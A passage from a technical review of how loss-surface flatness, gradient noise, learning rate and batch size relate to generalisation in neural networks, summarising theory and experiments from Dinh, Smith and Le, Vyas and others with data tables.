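With a million parameters of curvature 1, the same calculation gives a square root above 8, so the bound is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. In real networks the loss is nearly flat in most directions, so Q can be almost as wide as P in those directions with little increase in the loss. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy got an informative bound for large networks on MNIST by optimising the bound directly.

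For a sharp minimum, a PAC-Bayes bound shows only that this method can't guarantee good predictions, not that the predictions are bad. Ahmed and colleagues also derive a bound that contains sharpness explicitly. They say it favours flat minima, but as printed it gets smaller as sharpness increases, so it can't support a link between flatness and better generalisation.

### From parameters to inputs

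Flatness also limits how quickly a network's output can change with its input. Consider a network with output f, a target y, and a loss of half the squared error. For one example, the curvature of the loss along a parameter θ is

(∂f/∂θ)² + (f − y) · ∂²f/∂θ².

If the network fits every training example exactly, f − y is always zero and only the first term remains. The trace of the Hessian is then the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters, averaged over the examples.

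The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so a change in W and a change in x affect the rest of the network in the same way. Chao Ma and Lexing Ying used this fact in 2021 to connect flatness with smoothness. At each training example,

length of the input gradient ≤ (size of W / length of x) × (length of the gradient with respect to W).

For example, if every input has length 10, W has size 5 and the Hessian trace is 4, the typical input gradient is at most 1. With a trace of 400, it could be as large as 10.

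Flatness limits the slope of the learned function at the training examples, but constrains the function less between them. The limit also depends on the size of the first-layer weights W, so a function can still be steep at a flat minimum if W is large.

### The same function at any sharpness

In the earlier model a·b·x, every pair of weights with ab = 1 computes the same function, f = x. With a single training example at x = 1 and a target of 1, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at these minima is a² + b², which varies from pair to pair.

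| a | b | Function | Largest eigenvalue | Curvature along b, times b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | x | 1,000,000 | 1 |

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) shows that in deep networks whose units compute max(0, ·), scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down by the same factor changes the curvature of the loss but leaves every prediction the same. Any minimum that predicts well can therefore be turned into an arbitrarily sharp one that makes the same predictions, so curvature alone can't determine performance on held-out data.

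The objection shows that lopsided minima like a = 1,000 and b = 0.001 exist, but it doesn't show that training ends up at them. Sharpness could therefore still be informative about the minima that SGD finds from ordinary starting points. However, the objection does mean that sharpness comparisons are unreliable between networks whose weights differ in scale, and changing the learning rate or weight decay alters that scale.

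### How flat a bad solution can be

In the two-weight example, rescaling can raise the largest eigenvalue without limit but can't lower it below 2|ab|, which is 2 here. A network that predicts badly also has such a floor. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, asked whether that floor can be as low as the curvature of the flattest network that fits the data.

They studied networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, where the target depends on only a few directions in the input. There are as many training examples as input dimensions, and at least as many hidden units, which lets many different networks fit the data perfectly. They measured sharpness by the Hessian trace. For ReLU units, the lowest trace reachable by rescaling the weights without changing the network's outputs is proportional to the sum, over hidden units, of the length of the incoming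 weight vector times the size of the outgoing weight.

The first theorem concerns networks that fit the data with incoming weights pointing in the wrong directions. With high probability, even after the best rescaling, such a network has a trace about √N times that of the flattest fit, where N is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second theorem concerns targets that are sums of functions, each depending on one direction of the input. If the label noise is low and the network can represent the target closely, every fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the flattest fit's has a held-out loss that shrinks as a power of N.

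Dinh and colleagues' objection doesn't rule out a link between flatness and generalisation, at least for this kind of network, but the link holds only for the flattest solutions. You can sharpen a network that generalises well until its trace matches that of one that generalises poorly, so an intermediate trace doesn't predict held-out performance.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

Another reply is to measure something that rescaling can't change, such as Smith and Le's evidence ratio or the loss increase ½hδ² caused by a shift δ between the training and test minima. Rescaling that multiplies the curvature h by 100 also divides δ by 10, so the loss increase stays the same.

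Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies the curvature in a layer by the size of its weights. The last column of the table above shows a simple version of this measure.

Ahmed and colleagues instead divide the curvature by the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each parameter. Their Riemannian sharpness is the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian. It stays the same under any smooth change of parameters that preserves the function. But if the loss is a negative log-probability and the predicted probabilities match the data, G equals H and the trace is the number of parameters, so Riemannian sharpness can't distinguish between such minima.

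Computing G exactly is impractical for a large network, so they estimated only its diagonal and added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that the estimate isn't exactly invariant. It also added little information in their SGD experiments. Across three batch sizes and two data sets, it was roughly 430 to 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace, so the two measures ranked the networks in the same order.

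A shortcut can also lose the invariance of the quantity it approximates. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a popular shortcut for the relative flatness of a classifier's last layer. It multiplies the squared size of the weight matrix, the squared length of the layer's input, and one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. The matrix has one row per class. Adding the same numbers to every row shifts all the class scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the size of the matrix.

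For example, some software fixes one class's weights at zero. This makes the shortcut twice as large, averaged over the choice of class, as it is with weights centred on zero. In five ordinary ResNets that Opazo trained without this convention, the shortcut started only 10 to 12 per cent above its centred value and moved closer to it during training. The flaw therefore hardly affects measurements on networks like these, but it matters more when researchers use the shortcut as a training objective.

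### Accuracy and sharpness across training runs

Early studies, including one by Keskar and colleagues, found that flatter networks tended to do better on held-out data. But a large 2023 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this correlation depends on the model, and that sharpness often correlates more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with held-out performance. The learning rate also affects a network in ways unrelated to flatness, so if runs differ in learning rate, sharpness and accuracy can be correlated even though neither influences the other.

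Ahmed and colleagues varied only the learning rate, keeping the batch size at 128 and running each setting once. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 20 epochs and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30.

| Learning rate | MNIST: sharpness | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: sharpness | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 0.968 | 1,176,416 | 0.717 |
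| 0.01 | 7,629 | 0.981 | 386,314 | 0.807 |
| 0.05 | 168 | 0.985 | 148,640 | 0.748 |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 0.977 | 95,287 | 0.609 |

On MNIST, sharpness fell and accuracy rose as the learning rate increased to 0.05, but both trends reversed at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, sharpness fell throughout as the learning rate increased, but accuracy peaked at a rate of 0.01 and then dropped from 0.807 to 0.609. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the network couldn't train stably at the highest rate, and that sharpness predicts accuracy only after training has converged.

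This fits the theory, since a PAC-Bayes bound adds the training loss to the penalty for sharpness, and a flat region with a high loss has a poor guarantee. The finding also limits the practical use of sharpness, because choosing the learning rate with the flattest result would have picked the best of the four on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10.

### Sharper networks that do better

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared regularisers rather than noise levels. They trained image networks with no regularisation, with weight decay and with data augmentation (random crops and flips), each with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes every gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. None of the six conditions included dropout, so the results don't show whether it follows the same pattern.

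Each condition used ten random seeds, and runs with the same seed had the same initial weights and data order across conditions. The table shows the averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Rescaling between layers does not change either sharpness measure, and higher values mean sharper minima.

| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
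| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

Accuracy rose with sharpness across the rows, whichever of the two sharpness measures was used. The sharper networks also performed better on corrupted images, and their predictions disagreed less often between two runs that differed only in seed.

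This isn't a universal rule either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the radius within which SAM looks for a higher loss, accuracy rose to 83.5 per cent at a radius of 0.25. At 0.5, the Fisher–Rao norm rose further but accuracy fell to 62.9 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM alone gave a better and slightly flatter network than no regularisation.

They argue that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is, and tested this on a problem with two classes of points arranged in concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks had to learn a tighter boundary and the minima became sharper, but all the networks still classified every training and test point correctly. Sharpness can therefore differ without a difference in held-out accuracy, even when the measure is unaffected by rescaling. When they gave some points random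 labels instead, the minima became sharper and accuracy fell.

The CIFAR-10 comparison has a simpler possible explanation. With cross-entropy loss, an example that the network classifies with probability p adds curvature roughly in proportion to p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces that contribution about a hundredfold without changing the predicted class. The unregularised networks fitted every training image, with an average training loss of about 0.0001, while the augmented networks classified only about 98 to 99 per cent correctly. Much of the augmented networks' extra sharpness could therefore come from their less extreme fit to the training set rather than from a more intricate function.

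In either case, it isn't safe to use sharpness to rank networks trained with different regularisers, though it can still be informative within one group. Among the unregularised networks, trained at two learning rates and two batch sizes, flatter minima had clearly smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, but there was no such relation among the networks trained with both augmentation and SAM.

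### Changing flatness on purpose

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that push training towards flat minima and test whether held-out performance improves. Grokking suits such tests because a network first fits its training data and only much later, often suddenly, predicts held-out data well. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. The networks trained on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers, in full batches, so there was no minibatch noise.

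Harwani compared weight decay, SAM, both together and neither. A run counted as successful if training and held-out accuracy both exceeded 99 per cent. The table shows results for a one-layer transformer and modulus 97, with five runs per row.

| Training | Successful runs | Epoch of success | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | – | 0.0017 |
| SAM, radius 0.5 | 0 | – | 0.00028 |
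| SAM, radius 1.25 | 0 | – | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 5 | 11,169 | 0.16 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 1 | 5 | 2,798 | 0.73 |

Across all the settings, SAM without weight decay produced the flattest minima, but none of its 180 runs succeeded, and its average held-out accuracy stayed between 28 and 45 per cent. With weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 of 200 runs succeeded, and most of them ended at much sharper minima. So in these tasks flatness was not sufficient for generalisation, and low absolute curvature was not necessary.

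Adding SAM to weight decay led to success up to four times as early. Each SAM update requires two gradients, so the saving in computation is closer to twofold. The gain grew with SAM's radius up to a point and then shrank. Harwani found similar speedups on image and text classification.

Harwani takes this as evidence that flatness speeds up generalisation, but the table doesn't show that directly. The successful one-layer networks trained with SAM ended at sharper minima than those trained with weight decay alone, and with two layers the order was reversed. SAM clearly speeds up the transition, but it could do so by changing the path of training, however flat the final minimum is.

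A small theoretical example supports that reading. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. One network memorises the data with one hidden unit per training example, and outputs zero for every other input. A second network has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is correct for every input. With d = 20 and 100 training examples, both networks can fit the data with a Hessian trace of 22, but the squared weights and biases add up to 38,200 in the first and 16 in the second. Weight decay therefore favours the second network, even though the traces are equal.

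The example also shows why the link between flatness and smoothness needs a limit on the weights. At a training example, the gradient of the memorising network's output with respect to its input has length √20 (about 4.5), compared with √2 (about 1.4) for the network that learned the rule. Vardhan and colleagues discuss a closely related counterexample, which they attribute to inputs that are all ±1. They argue that it doesn't carry over to the Gaussian inputs in their theorems.

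SAM can still push training out of the memorising solution, because it lowers the curvature at which a minimum becomes unstable. In the approximation Harwani uses, SAM turns a curvature h into an effective curvature h(1 + γh), where γ grows with the radius. At a learning rate of 0.01 and with γ = 0.01, the stability limit falls from 200 to 100. A memorising solution with a curvature of 150 would then be stable under gradient descent but not under SAM. SAM can escape in this way even if it has no bias towards solutions that generalise.

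In the opposite experiment, Ting Han and colleagues pushed training towards sharp minima in 2025 and found that generalisation came later, which they took as evidence that flatness is necessary. They used the shortcut for relative flatness that Opazo criticised. To test whether the flaw matters in training, Opazo made pairs of networks with identical predictions but shortcut values that differed by a factor of 100. After one training step on each network, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. When the weights were centred first, the predictions stayed practically identical. The results of an experiment with the uncentred shortcut therefore depend partly on how the software stores the weights.

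Opazo also ran longer experiments with the uncentred shortcut on CIFAR-10. Networks pushed towards sharp minima averaged 10.6 percentage points lower test accuracy than ordinarily trained ones, and gained 11.9 points once the push stopped and the optimiser settings changed. But they didn't consistently fit the training data first and generalise later. Three of the five runs fitted the training data, but their test accuracy didn't lag enough to count as delayed generalisation, and the other two lagged but didn't fit the training data. The push seems to have slowed learning in general, so these runs don't isolate the effect of flatness on generalisation. Opazo's runs on modular addition were also inconclusive, including those that used the exact relative flatness instead of the shortcut.

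## Which learning rates and batch sizes improve held-out performance

Sharpness doesn't reliably predict held-out performance, so it is safer to measure that performance directly at different learning rates and batch sizes. Image classifiers that pass over the same data many times do better with a moderate amount of gradient noise than with very little, even in comparisons that are fair to large batches. Language models that see each example once don't seem to get this benefit. For them, a smaller batch mainly means more updates from the same amount of text.

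### An accuracy peak at a moderate batch size

In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that test accuracy often fell when they increased the batch size at a fixed learning rate, even if they kept training until the loss stopped improving. Smith and Le studied this effect on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a training set small enough to use in full at every step. Their network had one hidden layer of 800 units and no penalty on the weights, and they trained it with a learning rate of 1 and momentum of 0.9.

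With batches of 30, the network learned more slowly than with all 1,000 images at once, but after about a thousand updates it was clearly more accurate on test images. Smith and Le then tried batch sizes from 1 to 1,000, with 10,000 updates each. The network couldn't learn with batches smaller than about 10. Above that size, test accuracy rose to a peak and then declined as the batches got larger.

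They repeated the sweep at other learning rates, using 10,000/η updates so that every run covered the same time in the differential equation. The best batch size was proportional to η over two orders of magnitude. At η = 1, it was also proportional to the number of training images N, once N exceeded about 20,000. So the best temperature η/B didn't depend on the learning rate, but above that size it halved when the data doubled. This agrees with their Bayesian argument, in which the temperature that matches the posterior is proportional to 1/N. The disadvantage of large batches also shrank as the training set grew.

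### Untuned rates and unequal step counts

In 2018 Christopher Shallue and colleagues argued that many such comparisons are unfair to large batches. A learning rate shared by every batch size may be far too low for the large ones, and training for the same number of epochs gives the small ones many more updates. For example, 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 is about 78,000 updates at a batch size of 128, but only about 2,400 at 4,096.

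In one sweep, Smith and Le gave every batch size 10,000 updates but also the same learning rate. Their results at other rates suggest how much accuracy a large batch could recover. Peak accuracy stayed the same up to a learning rate of about 3 and then fell rapidly. A batch three times as large as the best one at η = 1 could therefore match its accuracy at a higher learning rate, but one thirty times as large probably couldn't.

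*Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian-first language models, compares seven batch sizes from 4 to 256 at one learning rate. The loss was lowest at 64, and the developers used that size for all their production runs. They warn that the test doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because a learning rate that suits one batch size may not suit another.

### Equal steps and tuned learning rates

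Smith, Elsen and De dealt with both objections in their experiments training a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. Every run had 9,765 updates, whatever its batch size. For each batch size they tried a grid of learning rates, trained the network 15 times at each rate, and averaged the test accuracy of the best 12 runs. They held the learning rate constant for the first half of training and then halved it ten times.

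The table shows the results at the best initial learning rate for each batch size. The rate includes the factor 1/(1−m) for momentum m, and the temperature is this rate divided by the batch size.

| Batch size | Epochs | Best learning rate | Temperature | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 512 | 100 | 4 | 0.0078 | 0.171 | 94.2% |
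| 1,024 | 200 | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 16 | 0.0039 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.0020 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 0.0010 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Raising the batch size from 2,048 to 16,384 cut the training loss by two thirds but lowered test accuracy from 94.9 to 92.5 per cent. Poor optimisation can't explain the drop, because the run at 16,384 had as many updates, a tuned learning rate and a lower training loss. Smith, Elsen and De also tested whether overtraining was the cause, since that run made 3,200 passes over the data, but training with fewer updates didn't improve test accuracy.

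Smaller batches did worse because 9,765 updates gave them too few passes over the data. At a batch size of 256, that is only 50 epochs, and the training loss was still high at the end. All batch sizes up to 512 do equally well when trained for the same number of epochs, so the best size depends on whether updates or epochs are limited.

The temperature in the table doesn't explain every row. The network trained with a batch size of 8,192 had a lower temperature than the one trained with 16,384, but was 2.1 points more accurate. The experiment is strong evidence that very large batches can harm held-out performance, but weaker evidence that the initial η/B alone determines how much. Smith, Elsen and De also chose the learning rates by test accuracy, so the accuracies are probably slightly too high.

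They found similar drops at very large batch sizes without batch normalisation, on CIFAR-100, and in an autoencoder and an LSTM language model. Shallue and colleagues had themselves seen ResNet-50 do worse on ImageNet test images when trained with large batches, though they argued that stronger explicit regularisation could narrow the gap.

### Hot at the start, cold at the end

If the only aim is to lower the training loss, a longer run should need a lower effective temperature. The parameters have more time to move, so a smaller learning rate can still reach a minimum, and it leaves less excess loss there. Smith, Elsen and De tested whether the same is true for held-out performance. They trained the Wide-ResNet with a batch size of 64 for between 50 and 6,400 epochs.

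As the number of epochs rose 128-fold, the learning rate that minimised the training loss fell by a factor of 16. The rate that maximised test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2, and without batch normalisation it didn't fall. Test accuracy levelled off after about 800 epochs with batch normalisation and began to fall after 400 without it.

In these runs the final learning rate was always the initial rate divided by 1,024, so the experiment couldn't show whether the heat mattered early or late. They therefore tuned the initial and final rates separately:

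- For test accuracy, the best initial rate stayed the same for all budgets above 400 epochs, while the best final rate fell rapidly as the budget grew.
- The best initial rate for test accuracy was higher than the best one for training loss, and the best final rate was lower.
- The best initial rate was much more sharply defined than the best final rate, so it is the more important one to tune.

The pattern resembles annealing. An early hot phase influences which region the network ends up in, and rapid cooling then lowers the loss without giving the network time to leave. The pattern also agrees with Yang, Zhang and colleagues' observation that SGD freezes partway through training, when it stops moving between valleys. But because the batch size was fixed, these runs can't separate the effect of early noise from that of the curvature limit 2/η.

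Smith, Elsen and De recommend a schedule with one free setting, the initial learning rate, for training similar classifiers. They suggest finding a good value in short runs and refining it in longer ones, since that value changes little with the number of epochs. One can then save time by using more processors, raising the batch size and learning rate together until the rate reaches its stability limit.

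### The best temperature for a given network and data set

If η/B is what matters, runs with different learning rates and batch sizes but the same ratio should do equally well on new data. Gomez-Uribe (2022) tested this in *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging* with a ResNet of 2.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10. For each random seed, he pooled the training and test images and split them again so that the results wouldn't depend on one particular split. The learning rate decayed on a cosine schedule, and he defined the temperature using the initial learning rate.

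The runs fell on a single curve for training loss and another for test loss when plotted against temperature, whatever their combination of η and B. At low temperatures, the gap between test and training loss was close to a/T + b, where a and b are fitted constants. The training loss there was only about a hundredth of the test loss, so raising the temperature lowered the test loss by shrinking the gap. At higher temperatures, the network began to misclassify training images and test performance got worse, so the best temperature was in between. Gomez-Uribe derived the shape of the curve from the stationary distribution of SGD, using several approximations, but acknowledges that the theory only partly answers most of his questions.

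Network width also changes the best temperature. In *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) trained families of networks that differed only in width on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. They trained each network 20 times per setting, keeping the learning rate constant during each run and training long enough for test accuracy to settle. They estimated the best temperature in two ways, by varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate and by varying the learning rate at a fixed batch size. The two estimates agreed closely, and the best accuracies were the same.

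To compare widths, they divided the temperature by the square of the typical initial weight, because a step of a given size matters more when the weights are small. Without batch normalisation, the best value of this normalised temperature was proportional to the width. The most common initialisation makes the squared size of the weights inversely proportional to the width, so the best η/B doesn't depend on width.

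With this initialisation, the highest stable learning rate falls as one over the network's width. Suppose the best η/B is 0.001 at every width, and the highest stable rate for one network is 0.1. The largest batch that reaches the best η/B is then 100. For a network four times as wide, the highest stable rate is 0.025 and the largest such batch is 25. At a hundred times the original width, the largest such batch is a single example, and wider networks can't reach the best η/B at all. The wider networks were still more accurate on test data, so this limit isn't a reason to prefer narrow ones.

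Whether noise helps depends on the kind of training. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, varied the temperature and a factor α that multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. In this regime, called lazy training, the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. When α is small, the weights must change a lot, and the network learns new features. Sclocchi and colleagues trained every network until its hinge loss was exactly zero, so no run did worse because it stopped too soon.

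With 1,024 training images, the lowest test error came from feature learning at a fairly high temperature, proportional to the highest at which training still converged. In lazy training, raising the temperature increased a convolutional network's test error on CIFAR-10. With more training images, raising the temperature increased the error at first, then reduced it past a threshold. This threshold fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of images, so four times the data roughly halved it.

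Sclocchi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the weights moving farther, not to flat minima. As in the perceptron, noise enlarges the useless weights, so the useful ones must grow more before the network fits its data. The threshold was close to the temperature at which the weights changed by about as much as their initial size, which is where lazy training ends. Lowering α, which makes the network's initial output smaller, also ends lazy training, but it sometimes had the opposite effect on test error, so it isn't equivalent to raising the temperature.

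### Replacing noise with a penalty

In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues claimed that full-batch training can match SGD on held-out data if explicit penalties replace the effect of the noise. Smith and Le's 1,000-digit experiment gives this some support. Adding a penalty on squared weights greatly narrowed the gap between the full batch and batches of 30. The full batch with the penalty was slightly less accurate on test images than small batches without it, but its test loss was lower and no longer rose late in training.

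One possible reason is the finite-step correction to SGD, which contains a term proportional to η/B that penalises differences between batch gradients. Full-batch training lacks this term, but one can add a similar penalty to the loss. If that gives the same improvement in held-out performance, the improvement doesn't require randomness itself.

The claim is compatible with the Wide-ResNet results, because SGD can provide useful regularisation even if something else could too. A fair test of whether noise adds anything would apply the same penalties to small and large batches and tune their strength for each. A penalty that helps only the large batch probably substitutes for noise, but the original gap between the batch sizes remains unexplained if the penalty helps both equally.

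### Training that sees each example once

In all these experiments, the networks saw the same examples many times. This offline training can fit chance features of a particular data set, and noise may limit that. Large language models mostly train online, seeing each example once, so every batch is a fresh sample from the data distribution. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) asked in *Beyond Implicit Bias* whether noise still helps in that case.

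They compared the two kinds of training on three tasks: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10; a ConvNeXt-T, a more recent image network, on ImageNet; and GPT-2 small on C4, a collection of web text. ImageNet is too small for a useful single pass, so they imitated online training with ten epochs and random changes to the images. They plotted test performance against the number of updates.

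In offline training, runs with little noise improved faster at first but then levelled off at a worse loss than runs with more noise. In online training, the runs with less noise stayed ahead throughout. The offline curves initially followed the online ones, which suggests that noise helps only once the network starts to exhaust its data. This fits the earlier finding that the disadvantage of large batches shrinks as the training set grows.

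Vyas and colleagues tested two explanations for the online result. Large batches might lead to a better region that noisy runs can't reach, or all the runs might follow nearly the same path, with noise only adding to the loss. They trained one network with a large batch and one with a small batch, then switched the second to the large batch partway through. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve as the run that had used the large batch from the start. For GPT-2 small, the curve was shifted to the right because the noisy run had made less progress, while CIFAR-5m needed no shift. Reducing the batch size partway through made the loss jump up to the small-batch curve.

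In the thermal picture, cooling removes the excess loss and leaves the progress the network has made along the valley. Vyas and colleagues call the shared route the "golden path". They proved a version of the idea for a bowl-shaped loss with constant noise, where the average position of the parameters exactly follows the path of noiseless gradient descent and more noise never lowers the average loss. But a bowl has only one minimum, so noise couldn't change the destination there. The switching experiments are better evidence that real networks behave similarly.

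Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay can still improve online training, where the data are always fresh, so it wasn't obvious in advance that noise would give no benefit. Their comparison also doesn't account for the amount of data used. At equal numbers of updates, a batch 16 times as large uses 16 times as much data.

### Language models with a fixed supply of tokens

Developers of language models usually have a fixed budget of text and computation, so comparing runs at equal numbers of tokens is more useful to them. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens of educational web text. They tried batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens with four optimisers, and tuned the learning rate and momentum settings at each size.

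All four optimisers reached their lowest validation loss at the smallest batch size. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues. Training on 600 million tokens allows about 1.2 million updates at a batch size of 1 but fewer than 300 at 4,096. Marek and colleagues suggest that language model training stops far from a minimum, where the gradient is still strong compared with its noise. Averaging over more examples then improves each step too little to make up for taking fewer steps.

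Earlier studies had found that very small batches do worse in language modelling. Marek and colleagues traced one such result to Adam's β₂ setting, which determines how quickly the optimiser discounts past squared gradients. With the usual value of 0.95, the weight of a squared gradient halves after about 14 updates. At a batch size of 1, they cover only 14 sequences, so the estimate of the gradient's typical size is very noisy.

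They proposed to keep the memory constant in tokens instead. When the batch size changes from B to B*, they raise β₂ to the power B*/B, so 0.95 at a batch size of 16 becomes 0.997 at a batch size of 1. When they repeated the earlier study with this change and no other retuning, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

The best learning rate for Adam didn't follow the square-root rule. It rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, whereas the rule predicts a factor of 32. If Adam's temperature is proportional to η/√B, the best temperature was about ten times lower at the larger batch size. The evidence against the rule is weaker than it appears, because at a batch size of 1 nearly every learning rate tested gave almost the same loss.

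With larger models, the advantage of tiny batches was smaller or less certain. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, batch sizes of 1 and 512 reached similar losses after tuning. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with a batch size of 1 beat a standard configuration with a batch size of 512, but Marek and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the standard configuration. *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates* (2025) reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT model, trained on 46 million tokens with a new optimiser, reached a validation loss of about 4.0 at every batch size tested from 8 to 64 when the learning rate was tuned for each.

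Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the processors fully busy. This may be a few thousand tokens on a single device, but it can be many millions on a large cluster.

### Growing the batch during pretraining

The best batch size also changes during training. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou and colleagues trained models with between 122 million and 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At equal numbers of tokens, smaller batches had lower loss early in training, but larger batches did later.

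McCandlish and colleagues' formula for the improvement from one update explains the crossing. If the curvature is 1 in every direction and the learning rate η is small, an SGD step lowers the loss on average only if

B > ½ · η · (gradient noise scale).

The gradient noise scale rises as the loss falls, so a batch that is large enough early in training eventually becomes too small. The formula doesn't account for Adam, which Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments, and real curvature varies widely. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the trend than for choosing a batch size.

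They then trained two versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with a batch that grew from 2 million to 4, 5 and 6 million tokens, increasing every 125 billion tokens. Compared with a fixed batch of 4 million, the growing batch gave a lower training loss and better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests. The advantage persisted through a final phase with a falling learning rate. Part of the gain may have come from extra updates, since training with the growing batch used small batches for the first quarter of the tokens and so made about 12 per cent more updates.

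Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size at each change gave no further benefit. This makes sense if the larger batch helps by cooling the run, because a higher learning rate heats it again. Reducing the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01 also nearly eliminated the advantage of the larger batch, although that setting gave worse models overall. In a network with normalisation layers and settled weights, SGD's temperature is proportional to the square root of weight decay, so a tenfold reduction lowers it about threefold. If something similar holds for Adam, those runs were already cooler and had less thermal loss for a larger batch to remove.

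Another reason to increase the batch size during training is that gradient noise may grow as the parameters move. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports this for OLMo2 language models of several sizes. The paper measured the variance of the gradient after shifting the parameters by random amounts in random directions, without any training. The variance grew with distance from the initial parameters, and it grew faster in larger models. Training doesn't move the parameters in random directions, so these measurements only suggest how the noise changes during a real run.

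### Retuning at every batch size

The best optimiser also depends on the batch size. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam with SGD on text, images, DNA sequences and molecular graphs. The experiments used the same number of training samples at each batch size, with learning rate and momentum tuned for both optimisers. Larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam in every task, but Adam overtook SGD at much larger batch sizes for images than for text. The gap between the optimisers shrank as the training loss approached zero in runs with many epochs, but persisted in runs shorter than one epoch. The reported results are mainly training losses, which are close to the loss on new data in online training but can be very different in offline training.

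Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found that the ranking of newer optimisers can also reverse as batch size changes. They trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with batches from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and retuned every optimiser at every size. SOAP had the lowest validation loss up to 1 million tokens, by as much as 0.012. At 2 million it was third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Both optimisers rescale their updates using gradient statistics for whole weight matrices, so noisier gradients affect them differently.

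Dang and colleagues also searched for a rule that would make retuning unnecessary. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have nearly the same size in every direction of a weight matrix, and Adam for the remaining parameters. They tuned the settings at one reference batch size and tested 216 rules for transferring them to larger batches. For language models, the best single rule left the learning rates unchanged and increased the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For online training on CIFAR-5m, the best rule increased the learning rates in proportion to the square root of the batch size and left the weight decay unchanged. Within language modelling, this square-root rule was better than the weight-decay rule for batches of up to 512,000 tokens and worse from 1 million.

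In a normalised network trained with SGD, the rule for language models would keep the temperature constant once the weights settle, because raising the weight decay makes up for the larger batch. The rule looks strange if temperature is only η/B, which leaves out weight decay. But Muon isn't SGD, and the weights may not settle in so short a run, so the rule's match with the SGD result could be a coincidence.

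Dang and colleagues explain why a single rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size fails. In a bowl-shaped loss with Muon-like updates, the best learning rate grows roughly as the square root of the batch size in directions where noise dominates, and nearly in proportion to the batch size in directions with high curvature and little noise. A network has both kinds of direction but usually uses one learning rate for all of them.

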